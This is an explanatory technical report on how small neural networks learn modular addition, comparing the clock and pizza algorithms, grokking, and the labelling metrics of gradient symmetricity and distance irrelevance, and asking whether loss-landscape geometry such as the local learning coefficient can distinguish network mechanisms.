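# Clock and pizza algorithms for modular addition: can loss geometry tell them apart?

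## Modular addition networks and the question they are used to test

Modular addition means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. Researchers write this as a + b = c (mod p). For example, six hours after eight o'clock is two o'clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 (mod 12). Over the past few years, researchers have trained many small neural networks to do modular addition, mostly with a prime p such as 59, 97 or 113.

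Modular addition networks are worth studying because they reach perfect accuracy, are small enough for people to work out what their weights do, and seem to solve the task by more than one internal computation, or mechanism. Researchers can therefore use them to test the idea, from singular learning theory, that the shape of the loss around a trained network reflects how the network computes and not only what it outputs. Singular learning theory is a Bayesian theory of models in which many parameter settings give the same function.

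### The task and the networks

For a given p, the task is a table with p² entries, which is 25 for p = 5, 3,481 for p = 59 and 12,769 for p = 113. A network trains on part of the table and then has to fill in the rest. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) compares this to solving a Sudoku. The network receives each number as a separate abstract symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 4 comes after 3, or that either is a number.

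The network first turns each symbol into an embedding, a learned vector that represents it. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used a one-layer transformer with p = 113 and embeddings of 128 entries. Its input is a sequence of three symbols: a, b and an equals sign. The first stage, attention, moves information between positions. For each position, it computes how much to take from every other position and adds up the vectors there in those proportions. Because the proportions depend on the input, attention lets the network multiply one input-dependent quantity by another. The second stage is a multilayer perceptron with 512 hidden units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces a negative result with zero (ReLU). A final linear step produces p logits, one score for each possible answer, and the network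 outputs the answer with the highest logit.

A simpler network leaves attention out. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, study one whose logits are

f(a, b) = Σₘ ξₘ σ(⟨hₐ + h_b, θₘ⟩).

Here hₐ and h_b are the embeddings, θₘ holds the incoming weights of hidden unit m, σ is ReLU or squaring, and ξₘ holds the weights from that unit to the p logits. The two inputs enter only through their sum, so any interaction between a and b must come from σ. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reached nearly the same architecture by holding a transformer's attention constant, which leaves a network that works as a multilayer perceptron.

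Most of these experiments train with the cross-entropy loss. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials, and the loss on a pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the right answer. A network that spreads its probability evenly over 113 answers has a loss of about 4.7. The finished network of Nanda and colleagues had a test loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. The loss can never reach exactly zero, since once every answer is right, scaling up all the logits still lowers it slightly. Weight decay counteracts this scaling by shrinking every weight slightly at each training step.

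### Grokking

A network can do well on its training pairs by memorising them or by finding something that also works on pairs it has never seen. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, illustrates the difference with addition modulo p = 5. A lookup table that holds three sums gives no coherent answer for the unseen pair (2, 4), while the addition rule gives 1. This report calls networks that memorise "memorising networks" and those that also work on unseen pairs "generalising networks".

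Small networks trained on this sort of task often memorise the training examples first and generalise much later, rather abruptly. Power and colleagues named this effect grokking. In their best-known run, they trained a network on half of the table for division mod 97. Accuracy on the training half was near perfect within 1,000 optimisation steps, but accuracy on the other half took close to a million steps to reach a similar level. Nanda and colleagues saw the same pattern on addition mod 113. Their networks, trained on 30% of the pairs, fitted those pairs quickly and generalised after around 10,000 passes through the training data.

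Weight decay contributes heavily to this, though how much depends on the set-up. Power and colleagues found that it more than halved the data needed for generalisation compared with most other interventions, and Nanda and colleagues got no grokking without some form of regularisation. But the million-step division run used no weight decay, so weight decay cannot be necessary in every case.

Generalisation is also more gradual than the sudden rise in test accuracy suggests. Nanda and colleagues tracked how much the network relied on its generalising circuit and split training into memorisation, a long period in which the circuit forms, and a cleanup in which weight decay removes the remaining memorised answers. Test accuracy jumps during the cleanup, after the circuit is in place. So for part of training, the same weights contain both mechanisms, which complicates any method that assigns each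 network a single mechanism.

### Why numbers end up on a circle

A circle suits modular addition because both wrap round. The number a can be placed at the point (cos(2πka/p), sin(2πka/p)), where k is a whole number called the frequency. Adding p to a doesn't change its remainder, and it moves the point through k full turns, back to where it started. With p = 7 and k = 1, the numbers run round the circle in counting order. With k = 2, consecutive numbers lie two sevenths of a turn apart, and the order round the circle is 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3. When p is prime, every k from 1 to p − 1 gives each number from 0 to p − 1 its own point.

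A network can score a candidate answer c with cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which equals 1 when c is correct and less than 1 otherwise. With a single frequency k, the margin is small. For p = 113, some wrong answers score 0.998 whichever k the network uses. Adding the scores from several frequencies separates the correct answer much more clearly, because a wrong answer that scores close to 1 at one frequency usually scores much lower at another. The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed relied on frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2. Removing these five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing the others improved it slightly.

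Not all networks trained on modular addition have circular embeddings. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes these embeddings as a robust regularity across studies, which is true of the networks people have chosen to analyse. But when Zhong and colleagues applied a strict test of circularity to their trained transformers, only about a third of the one-layer models passed, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. The rest had embeddings on lines or on more tangled curves. The clock and pizza algorithms are both found in networks with circular embeddings.

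### The loss as a landscape

The two-layer transformer of Power and colleagues has about 400,000 weights, not counting the embeddings. If each weight is a coordinate, every setting of the weights is a point in a space of that many dimensions, and the loss is the height at that point. Researchers call this surface the loss landscape. Training moves mostly downhill on it, and a basin is a region around a low-loss solution.

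Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, describe grokking as a move from a memorising basin to a generalising one. Several basins have a training loss near zero, so training loss cannot distinguish them. In their account, the memorising and generalising basins differ in the volume of nearly optimal weights. They measure this with the local learning coefficient (LLC), an exponent for how fast that volume shrinks as the loss tolerance shrinks.

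Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the network's outputs unchanged, and so also its loss on the data. Many such changes are possible from any solution, so solutions lie along extended valleys, as *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) points out. The same paper tests whether the whole low-loss region is connected by searching for low-loss paths between separately trained networks. Repeated success supports that conjecture without proving it. If it is right, a memorising basin and a generalising basin need not be separated by a high-loss barrier, and "basin" is best read as a neighbourhood rather than a bowl with a single lowest point.

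### The claim, in a stronger and a weaker form

The loss at a single point in weight space depends only on the network's outputs. Two networks that assign the same probabilities as each other on every input therefore have the same loss, even if they compute those probabilities differently. Loss geometry describes how the loss changes when the weights change, which depends on how the network uses those weights to compute its outputs.

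*Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) illustrates this with two hypothetical systems for modular addition that give the same answers with the same confidence on every input. One stores a separate answer for every pair of numbers, and the other applies a single shared rule. Testing their predictions cannot distinguish them, but a small disturbance to the systems can, because changing one stored answer can leave all the others intact, while changing the shared rule alters many answers together.

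The loss can have different geometry around two settings of a model's weights even when both settings compute the same function in much the same way. Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, and outputs u·v·x, while the correct output is always 0, so that the squared error is proportional to u²v². The model is correct at u = 1, v = 0, where changing u alone leaves the loss at zero and changing v alone by a small amount ε raises it in proportion to ε². The model is also correct at u = v = 0, but there changing either weight alone leaves the loss at zero, and changing both by ε raises it only in proportion to ε⁴. It would be odd to call these two different algorithms, since the model multiplies the same two weights in both cases.

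Murfet and Troiani (2025) address this question theoretically in *Programs as Singularities*. They study Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer program, and let each entry of a machine's code be uncertain. This turns a discrete set of programs into a continuous space with a loss on it, where two algorithms that produce the same predictions can be at points with different local geometry. Murfet and Troiani also claim that the geometry reflects the program's internal structure. They support this claim with worked examples, and say that no general formal definition of internal structure exists to check it against.

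The claim about trained networks has a stronger and a weaker form. In the stronger form, measuring the loss around a network is enough to tell which algorithm it runs, without examining its internals. This requires networks with the same mechanism to give similar readings across random starts, widths and lengths of training, and networks with different mechanisms to give readings that don't overlap. In the weaker form, different mechanisms often differ in some geometric measure. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) makes roughly this claim when it says that the geometry of such models often reflects information about their internal structure. A gap between two group averages would satisfy the weaker form, even if the groups overlapped so much that nobody could classify a single network. The weaker form is also easy to satisfy because, with enough measures to choose from, some difference will turn up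 between almost any two groups of networks. That difference may come from the size of the weights or the number of frequencies rather than the mechanism.

The best evidence for something like the stronger form comes from outside neural networks. In *Interpretability for Turing Machines*, Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues (2026) examined 38,019 finite automata, simple machines that read a string and accept or reject it, all of which gave the same verdicts on a set of test strings. For each machine, they estimated how the parts of its code respond, under the local loss, to small shifts in the mix of inputs. The matrix of responses showed whether accepted and rejected strings pass through separate internal states, and within this set the correspondence held in both directions. Local geometry therefore identified one structural property, in machines whose workings were already known, but this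 took a whole matrix of measurements, whereas the LLC is a single number. For neural networks, Lžičař is more cautious and states that an unrestricted Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, does not determine which algorithm a network learned.

Some of the interest in the question comes from AI safety. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that standard testing is not enough, because two networks can perform equally well on their training data but compute their outputs in essentially different ways, and therefore behave differently on new inputs. A geometric measurement that revealed the mechanism would provide some of the information that behavioural tests miss.

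### Why modular addition

Modular addition has a small, finite set of inputs, so a researcher can run a network on all 3,481 or 12,769 pairs and compute its exact loss over the whole task. For language or images, only a sample is available. The LessWrong post *investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, an early attempt to estimate the LLC on this task, treated modular addition networks of about 500 to 8,000 neurons as an intermediate case between a two-neuron toy and a network for recognising handwritten digits. Theory still gave a predicted LLC at that size, so the estimates could be checked against it.

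Researchers have also reverse-engineered the circuits in these networks. Nanda and colleagues replaced their network's logits with a weighted sum of five cosines, which accounted for 95% of the variance and lowered the test loss. Few other trained networks have such a complete account of what they compute, and an interpretation based on loss geometry can't be checked without one.

Zhong and colleagues reported that some networks add two numbers, a and b, with the clock algorithm, which adds their angles by multiplying their coordinates. Others use the pizza algorithm, which averages the two points and finds the answer from the direction of the midpoint. Both reach perfect accuracy, so they look like a suitable test of whether loss geometry can distinguish mechanisms, but there are two complications. First, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*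 argues that the seemingly different solutions reflect one common abstract algorithm. If so, there may be less for the geometry to detect. Second, the two kinds of network rank the same answer first, but their outputs otherwise differ. The logit of the correct answer varies with the difference between a and b in a pizza network and mostly does not in a clock network, so a geometric difference between them could come from their outputs as well as from their mechanisms.

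## The clock and pizza algorithms step by step

The clock and pizza algorithms both start by placing each number a on a circle at (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p. Both end with a point at the angle w(a + b), which the network compares with the angle wc of each candidate answer c. To get from the points for a and b to this final point, the clock multiplies their coordinates, while the pizza averages the two points.

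Neither algorithm describes the networks without circular embeddings, whose workings Zhong and colleagues left to later research.

### The clock algorithm

The clock algorithm adds the angles wa and wb, as an hour hand does. Nanda and colleagues found it in their trained transformer and called it Fourier multiplication. Zhong and colleagues named it the clock algorithm.

The embeddings hold coordinates rather than angles, so the network has to add the angles through the angle-sum identities:

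cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin(w(a + b)) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

For p = 7 and k = 1, the number 2 sits at (−0.223, 0.975) and the number 3 at (−0.901, 0.434). Putting these into the identities gives (−0.223, −0.975), which is the point for 5. The pair (1, 4) gives the same point.

To score a candidate c, the network multiplies these two values by cos wc and sin wc and adds the results. The logit is then

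cos(w(a + b)) · cos wc + sin(w(a + b)) · sin wc = cos(w(a + b − c)).

For a given c, cos wc and sin wc are constants, so this step needs only a linear layer with the right weights. The angle-sum step is harder because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, which no linear layer can do.

Attention can, because it scales input-dependent vectors by input-dependent shares. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the equals sign pays almost no attention to itself. Each attention head therefore splits its attention between a and b, in shares of ½ + δ and ½ − δ. If v_a and v_b are the vectors that the head carries over from the two numbers, its output is

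½(v_a + v_b) + δ(v_a − v_b).

Nanda and colleagues found that δ is close to a multiple of cos wa − cos wb, up to a shift in phase. The vectors v_a and v_b contain terms such as sin wa and sin wb. Multiplying out (cos wa − cos wb)(sin wa − sin wb) gives −sin(w(a + b)), plus terms that depend on a alone or on b alone. So the head's output includes a multiple of sin(w(a + b)), one of the two values the clock algorithm needs.

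Only two of the network's four heads work this way, at frequencies 35 and 52. The other two have opposite attention patterns, so the parts that vary with the input cancel, and together these heads just enlarge the embeddings. The network also uses frequencies 14, 41 and 42, for which the multilayer perceptron must compute the products. The network in which Nanda and colleagues found the clock therefore does only some of its multiplication through attention, although the clock is usually summarized as multiplying that way.

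The perceptron's units behave as if they multiply. For 433 of the 512 units, a quadratic polynomial in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variance in activation. When Nanda and colleagues replaced those units with their polynomials, the loss rose by only 3%. The output weights then read ten directions in the perceptron's activations, one for cos(w(a + b)) and one for sin(w(a + b)) at each of the five frequencies. Keeping only those ten directions halved the loss, and removing them raised it above chance level.

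The clock formula is an idealisation. If a network multiplied two points exactly, moving one of them around a tiny circle would move the result around a tiny circle too. Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026), in *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*, tested this on Nanda and colleagues' network by shifting one embedding slightly in the plane of each circle and tracking the perceptron's output at that frequency. The output traced ellipses, typically about 1.9 to 2.6 times as long as they were wide, and in some regions it also went round in the opposite direction. The network still gets all 12,769 sums right, so the formula describes its answers on whole numbers much better than it describes how the perceptron responds to points in between. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, go further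 and argue that the ideal clock representation does not arise naturally in trained networks.

### The pizza algorithm

Zhong and colleagues found the pizza algorithm by asking what a transformer does when its attention is constant and so cannot multiply. Such a network can only add the two embeddings before the perceptron, which amounts to averaging them. The midpoint of the two points on the circle is

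cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The direction of the midpoint depends on a + b, the sum needed for the answer. Its distance from the centre is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which depends only on how far apart the two numbers are. The midpoint is near the edge of the circle when the numbers are neighbours on the circle, and near the centre when they are on opposite sides.

The midpoint's direction gives only half of the angle w(a + b), and this half is ambiguous because adding a full turn to the whole angle adds half a turn to the half. For example, among the pairs that sum to 5 modulo 7, again with k = 1, the midpoints of (2, 3) and (1, 4) lie in the direction 129°, while those of (0, 5) and (6, 6) lie in the opposite direction, 309°. All four midpoints are on one line through the centre. Each answer therefore corresponds to two opposite slices of the disc, which give the pizza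 algorithm its name. Doubling the angle removes the ambiguity, because doubling either direction gives 257°, the angle of the number 5.

A network can double an angle approximately with absolute values, using

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t.

Both sides equal 1 at 0°, 0 at 45° and −1 at 90°, and they never differ by more than 0.17. If the midpoint has coordinates (x, y), then |x| − |y| is roughly its length times cos(w(a + b)). Turning the axes by 45° gives (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2, which is roughly its length times sin(w(a + b)). ReLU units can supply the absolute values, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The last step is the same as in the clock and gives the logit

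|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

For (2, 3), the midpoint is (−0.562, 0.704), and the four absolute values turn it into (−0.143, −0.794). The result points at 260° instead of 257°, close enough that 5 still gets the highest score.

Zhong and colleagues point out that a network could finish more simply by projecting the midpoint onto the direction wc/2 for each answer c and taking the absolute value. But they did not commonly see networks do this, and it would produce a different pattern of logits.

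The networks Zhong and colleagues examined use many more than four absolute values. In one pizza network, which adds the embeddings and passes them through two hidden layers, 44 units process the largest circle. They used those units' weights to calculate the units' combined effect on one output coordinate as the midpoint goes round a circle. This effect closely follows 8 cos(2t + 2), a scaled and shifted cosine of the doubled angle. The second ReLU layer does almost nothing here, and removing it slightly lowered the loss.

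### How ReLU units double the angle

The weights of those 44 units look arbitrary individually, but *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains why they add up to such a clean result. The paper studied transformers with constant attention and p = 59, and found that each hidden unit deals mainly with one frequency. If we ignore the midpoint's length for now, the input to a unit is proportional to cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ), where φ is a phase particular to that unit. Its output weight for the answer c is proportional to cos(wc + 2φ), with the output phase almost exactly twice the input phase.

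In other words, a unit that responds most strongly to midpoints in one direction raises the logits of answers at twice that angle. One such unit gives a crude result. But the phases are spread fairly evenly round the circle, so the sum over all units at one frequency approximates an integral:

∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)),

with φ running over a full turn. To check this, substitute θ = φ + w(a + b)/2. The integral becomes cos(w(a + b − c)) times the integral of ReLU(cos θ) · cos 2θ, which equals ⅔. Yip and colleagues describe each unit as a rectangle under the curve, with a width set by the size of the unit's weights and a height set by its activation and output phase. The perceptron adds up the rectangles, as in a numerical integration exercise.

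In their main network, which uses four frequencies, the sum over units differs from the true integral by 3% to 5%. They also proved upper limits on this error from the weights, without running the network on every pair. The limits are loose, between 48% and 70%, but they hold for every input. Of 151 networks trained from different random starts, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every unit. In those 100, the measured errors were below 10% for 82% of the frequencies.

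He and colleagues found the same doubled phases in two-layer networks with p = 23, and tested which part of ReLU matters. ReLU(x) is the sum of x/2 and |x|/2. When the phases are spread evenly, the x/2 parts cancel across the units, leaving the |x|/2 parts. They replaced ReLU in a trained network with other functions, without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x| or x², and fell to about 4%, or chance level, with x or x³. So the network depends on the part of ReLU that treats positive and negative inputs alike, as the pizza algorithm requires.

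### Where the dependence on a − b comes from

The factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| may look like a quirk of one particular circuit, but Zhong and colleagues prove a short lemma that makes it much harder to avoid. Suppose a network treats its two inputs alike and combines them linearly before the first nonlinear step. Write x = wa and y = wb. Because swapping the inputs must not change anything, the two cosines need the same weight A, and the two sines need the same weight B. The input to any hidden unit is then

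A(cos x + cos y) + B(sin x + sin y) = cos((x − y)/2) · [2A cos((x + y)/2) + 2B sin((x + y)/2)].

The factor in front is the same for every unit, whatever A and B are. Its size scales the output of both ReLU and the absolute value, since ReLU(λu) = λ ReLU(u) for any positive λ, and the same holds for the absolute value. If x and y are half a turn apart, the factor is zero and every unit at that frequency receives zero input, so no later layer can recover the answer from that circle. The lemma doesn't apply to the clock because the clock's attention shares depend on the input, so it doesn't combine the embeddings linearly.

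Trained networks satisfy the lemma only approximately. Their hidden units have biases, constants added before the ReLU, which don't shrink along with the midpoint. In the 44-unit circuit, these biases are roughly 0.1 to 0.3, while the weights are around 1. Later layers can also behave less symmetrically than the first. Even so, Zhong and colleagues consider the logits' dependence on a − b so typical of the pizza algorithm that they define the algorithm by it rather than by any specific circuit.

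The lemma applies only when the two inputs have the same weights. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) analyses a network in which these weights differ. Each hidden unit has two random phases, φ₁ and φ₂. It adds cos(wa + φ₁) to cos(wb + φ₂), applies ReLU, and feeds the result to the answer c with weight cos(wc + φ₁ + φ₂). The paper proves that the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as the number of units grows.

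Averaged over the phases, this network's logits don't depend on a − b. Raising a and lowering b by the same amount has the same effect as shifting φ₁ and φ₂ by equal and opposite angles, which leaves φ₁ + φ₂ unchanged and the phases just as random as before. So a single ReLU layer with no attention can produce clock-like logits, and the a − b factor comes from adding the two inputs symmetrically rather than from the lack of a multiplication step.

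Experiments by Zhong and colleagues fit this. When they concatenated the two embeddings in a one-layer network instead of adding them, the correct logit generally depended very little on a − b, although these networks were also less likely to have circular embeddings. Learning a separate embedding for each input made little difference if the network still added them. Separate embeddings allow one circle to rotate relative to the other, which changes the values of a − b where the correct logit is weak but doesn't eliminate them.

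### Same answers, different logits

The margin of a correct answer is its logit minus the next highest one. With p = 7 and k = 1, the clock gives the correct answer a logit of 1 and its two neighbours cos(2π/7) = 0.623, so the margin is 0.377 for every pair. The pizza multiplies all the logits by the length of the midpoint, so a shorter midpoint gives a smaller margin. The table shows pairs that all sum to 5, using the ideal logit formulas.

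| Pair | Midpoint length, k = 1 | Margin with k = 1 | Margin with k = 1 and k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza, (6, 6) | 1.000 | 0.377 | 1.60 |
| Pizza, (2, 3) | 0.901 | 0.339 | 1.10 |
| Pizza, (0, 5) | 0.623 | 0.235 | 0.51 |
| Pizza, (1, 4) | 0.223 | 0.084 | 0.76 |
| Clock, every pair | not used | 0.377 | 1.60 |

Both algorithms output 5 every time, but they assign it different probabilities. If each network multiplies its single-frequency logits by 10 before the softmax, the clock gives 5 a probability of 96% for all of these pairs. The pizza gives it 94% for (2, 3) and only 49% for (1, 4).

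The clock and pizza algorithms therefore choose the same answer but produce different logits, so they don't compute exactly the same function. The common description of them as two ways of computing one thing is true only of the highest-scoring answer.

### Antipodal pairs and the use of several circles

The pizza algorithm is least reliable for pairs of numbers on opposite sides of the circle, which Zhong and colleagues call antipodal. On a clock face, with p = 12, the pairs (1, 7), (2, 8) and (3, 9) have the sums 8, 10 and 0, but all three midpoints lie at the centre, so a pizza algorithm using only this circle cannot distinguish them. When p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. For p = 59, the shortest midpoint has a length of 0.027, so a little noise can change the answer.

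A second frequency helps because it arranges the numbers differently. In the p = 7 example, 1 and 4 are nearly opposite at frequency 1 but nearly neighbours at frequency 2, where their midpoint has a length of 0.901. Adding the logits from the two circles raises the margin for (1, 4) from 0.084 to about 0.76. Of the four pairs, (0, 5) now has the smallest margin, because its numbers are nearly opposite at frequency 2. Adding frequency 3, the last distinct one for p = 7, brings the margin to 1.52 for every pair of different numbers.

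Some unevenness remains even with all three frequencies. A number added to itself has a margin of 3.5, the same as in the clock. For two different numbers, the answers with the next-highest logits are 2a and 2b. He et al. prove a similar result for networks that square their inputs instead of applying ReLU, which also squares the length factor. Even with every frequency present, the logits in those networks have false peaks at 2a and 2b, half as high as the peak at the correct answer.

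The clock has no antipodal weakness, but it also benefits from several frequencies when p is large. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* proves that the number of frequencies needed for a good margin grows only logarithmically with p. For clock-type logits with p = 59, its bound implies that four random frequencies have at least a 50% chance of putting the correct answer at least 0.4 ahead of every other answer. Consistent with this, Nanda and colleagues found three to five frequencies in each of their five main runs, as did Yip and colleagues in most of the networks they trained. Training rarely finds single-frequency solutions, although they exist.

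Zhong and colleagues tested how much two trained networks with p = 59 depend on having several circles. Model A, their example of a pizza network, has constant attention, and Model B, their example of a clock network, has ordinary attention. In a procedure they call circle isolation, they kept only some of the embeddings' principal components, the directions in which the embeddings vary most. Two components make one circle. They left all the other weights unchanged.

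Model A answered 32.8% of pairs correctly with one circle, and its accuracy dropped to zero at particular values of a − b. Its accuracy rose to 91.4% with three circles. Model B reached 100% with three circles, and its accuracy with one circle did not vary with a − b. This is good evidence for the pizza account of Model A, which predicts both which pairs should fail and how many circles the network needs.

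The logits of the isolated circles support the same conclusion. For each of the three circles, the pizza formula explains about 99% of the variance in Model A's logits, and the clock formula explains about 75%. When a paper reports a good fit to only one formula, the other may also fit well, because both contain the factor cos(w(a + b − c)). The clock formula would explain about 80% of the variance even in logits that matched the pizza formula exactly.

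### Accompanying pizzas

Model A also has three further circles, each with twice the frequency of one of the main three. Zhong and colleagues call these accompanying pizzas. On a circle of frequency 2k, the midpoint of a and b is

cos(w(a − b)) · (cos(w(a + b)), sin(w(a + b))),

where w is still the angle for frequency k. This midpoint already has the full angle w(a + b), so the network doesn't need to double anything. It subtracts the result, which adds

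−cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c))

to the logit of c. For nearly antipodal pairs, w(a − b) is close to half a turn, so −cos(w(a − b)) is close to 1 and the correct answer gets a boost exactly where the main pizza is weakest. When a = b the term counts against the correct answer, but there the main pizza is at its strongest.

In the p = 7 example with k = 1, the main pizza multiplies the logits by 1, 0.90, 0.62 and 0.22 for the pairs (6, 6), (2, 3), (0, 5) and (1, 4). Adding an accompanying pizza at half strength changes these factors to 0.50, 0.59, 0.73 and 0.67. The new factors are much more even, which makes the logits more like those of a clock.

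In the finished Model A, the accompanying pizzas contribute little to accuracy. On their own they get 16.7% of pairs right, and removing them lowers accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%. (The 91.4% above comes from a different test, which kept only the first six components.) In a network trained for only 600 passes through the data, removing one accompanying pizza lowered accuracy more, from 99.7% to 97.9%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that accompanying pizzas form early to cover the antipodal pairs, and that weight decay later prunes them.

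The logits can change a lot without affecting accuracy, which depends only on which logit is highest. Yip and colleagues looked at the logits and found a much larger effect. In about 84% of the hidden units they examined across their networks, the second strongest frequency is double the main one, with a phase that produces the same −cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c)) term. This term comes through the x/2 half of ReLU, which cancels out at the main frequency.

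As a result, the clock formula explains 98% of the variance in the complete logits of their main network and the pizza formula 86%, even though the network has constant attention and should be a pizza. When Yip and colleagues counted only what comes through the |x|/2 half of ReLU, the pizza formula explained 99% and the clock formula 85%. So the network doubles angles as the pizza algorithm describes, but its outputs look more like a clock's. Model A's logits, by contrast, depend strongly on a − b. Weight decay might explain the difference. Zhong and colleagues set it to 2 and Yip and colleagues to 0.01, and the lower setting would prune the accompanying circles far less. Neither paper tests this.

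## How networks are labelled, and whether the labels name different algorithms

Analysing a network by hand is too slow to repeat for hundreds of training runs. Zhong and colleagues therefore label networks using two numbers, gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance, which a program can calculate for any run. Neither calculation involves inspecting the hidden units, so a label is an inference about a network's mechanism from how its logits behave.

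### Gradient symmetricity

Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly a logit responds to small changes in the embeddings of the two inputs. Let Q_abc be the logit for the answer c when the inputs are a and b, and let E_a and E_b be the two embeddings. The gradient ∂Q_abc/∂E_a is the direction in which a small change to E_a raises the logit fastest. Gradient symmetricity is the average cosine similarity of the two gradients,

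s = (1/|S|) Σ sim(∂Q_abc/∂E_a, ∂Q_abc/∂E_b), with sim(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|),

where the sum runs over a set S of triples (a, b, c). Zhong and colleagues use 100 random triples. The result lies between −1 and 1, and it equals 1 when the two gradients always point the same way.

An ideal pizza network uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so a small change to E_a has the same effect as the same change to E_b, and s = 1. In an ideal clock with one frequency, the gradients for E_a and E_b are unit vectors at the angles w(c − b) and w(c − a), respectively. Their cosine similarity is cos(w(a − b)), which averages to zero over all pairs, so s = 0.

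With p = 59, Model A, the pizza example, has a gradient symmetricity of 99.37%, and Model B, the clock example, has 33.36%. One sentence in the paper mistakenly swaps the two labels, contradicting the measurements and the rest of the text. Model A probably falls slightly short of 100% because the transformer's skip connection adds the second number's embedding once more before the perceptron. Model B is a third of the way from the ideal clock's value to the ideal pizza's.

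A high value of s is good evidence against a clock but weak evidence for a pizza, because any network that adds the embeddings at the start has s = 1, whatever it does with the sum afterwards. Constant attention therefore almost guarantees a high value.

### Distance irrelevance

Distance irrelevance measures how little the correct answer's logit depends on a − b. Write L_ab for the logit of the correct answer to the pair (a, b). Then

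q = [average over d of std(L_ab for pairs with a − b = d)] / std(L_ab for all pairs),

where std is the standard deviation. If a − b fixes the correct logit completely, the logit doesn't vary among pairs with the same difference, and q = 0. If a − b has no bearing on it, those pairs vary about as much as all pairs do, and q is close to 1.

Model A has q = 0.17 and Model B has q = 0.85. When the spread of the correct logits is about the same at every difference, q equals √(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the variance in those logits that a − b accounts for. Under that assumption, a − b accounts for about 97% of the variance in Model A and 28% in Model B.

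q is 0 for an ideal pizza and undefined for an ideal clock, whose correct logit is the same for every pair, so the formula divides zero by zero. In a real clock network, q describes the remaining irregularities in that logit. Some of Model B's irregularities depend on a + b. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle at a time, pairs with the same sum received similar logits. They suspect that the network adds the angles almost perfectly and that the irregularities come from the last step, where it scores the answers.

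Because q is a ratio, it also doesn't measure the size of the effect. A network whose correct logits hardly vary would still count as a pizza if that variation followed a − b.

The cutoff is also a matter of choice. Zhong and colleagues describe q from 0 to 0.4 as typical of pizzas and from 0.4 to 1 as typical of clocks. But when they fit a boundary between the two, they count a run as a pizza if q < 0.6 and s > 98%. A run with q = 0.5 is therefore in the clock range but can still meet the criteria for a pizza.

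When the two measures conflict, Zhong and colleagues use distance irrelevance to decide whether a network is a pizza, and gradient symmetricity to rule out a clock. In their runs, a low q almost always came with an s close to 1. But the main network that Yip and colleagues studied shows how the two measures could conflict. It has constant attention, so its gradients must be nearly symmetric, which rules out a clock, yet the clock formula fits its logits better than the pizza formula does.

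A third way to label a network is to compare how well the two formulas fit its logits. Zhong and colleagues report this comparison only for Model A, whose logits fit the pizza formula much better. Model B's label therefore rests on its gradients, its logits for the correct answers and its behaviour when only some of its circles remain.

### Changing the attention rate

Models A and B differ in whether attention is constant or learned. To study what lies between, Zhong and colleagues introduced the attention rate α, which mixes the two:

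M′ = αM + (1 − α)J.

Here M is the matrix of attention weights that the network learns to compute, and J is a matrix of ones, which weights every position equally. The network is like Model A when α = 0 and like Model B when α = 1.

One set of one-layer transformers had a width of 128 and a random α between 0 and 1. In a second set, the width also varied, from 32 to 512. Each run made 20,000 training passes over 80% of the pairs. The analysis excludes runs that fell short of 100% accuracy on the remaining pairs, and the main comparison also excludes runs without circular embeddings.

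The circularity test checks whether each of the first four principal components of the embeddings is a wave with a single frequency. On average, one frequency has to account for at least 99.5% of a component. Only 34.31% of the one-layer networks passed, so the test removed most of the runs.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, by McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), offers an explanation for why some networks look non-circular. Plotting two components with different frequencies against each other, such as 35 and 8 in one network, produces a tangled curve instead of a circle. This explains the shapes in the plots but not the failed tests, because the test evaluates each component separately and would pass pure waves of different frequencies. Some networks with ordinary circles could still fail, because principal component analysis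 can mix two circles of about the same size, and these mixtures fail the test. So 34.31% may understate how many networks use circles.

Most of the circular runs are pizzas at low attention rates and clocks at high ones. The attention rate at which clocks replace pizzas rises almost linearly with width. Zhong and colleagues suggest that wider networks rely less on attention because widening adds capacity to the linear layers, while each attention share remains a single number. They saw the same change from pizzas to clocks with a smoother activation function, with separate embeddings for the two inputs and with an equals sign in the input.

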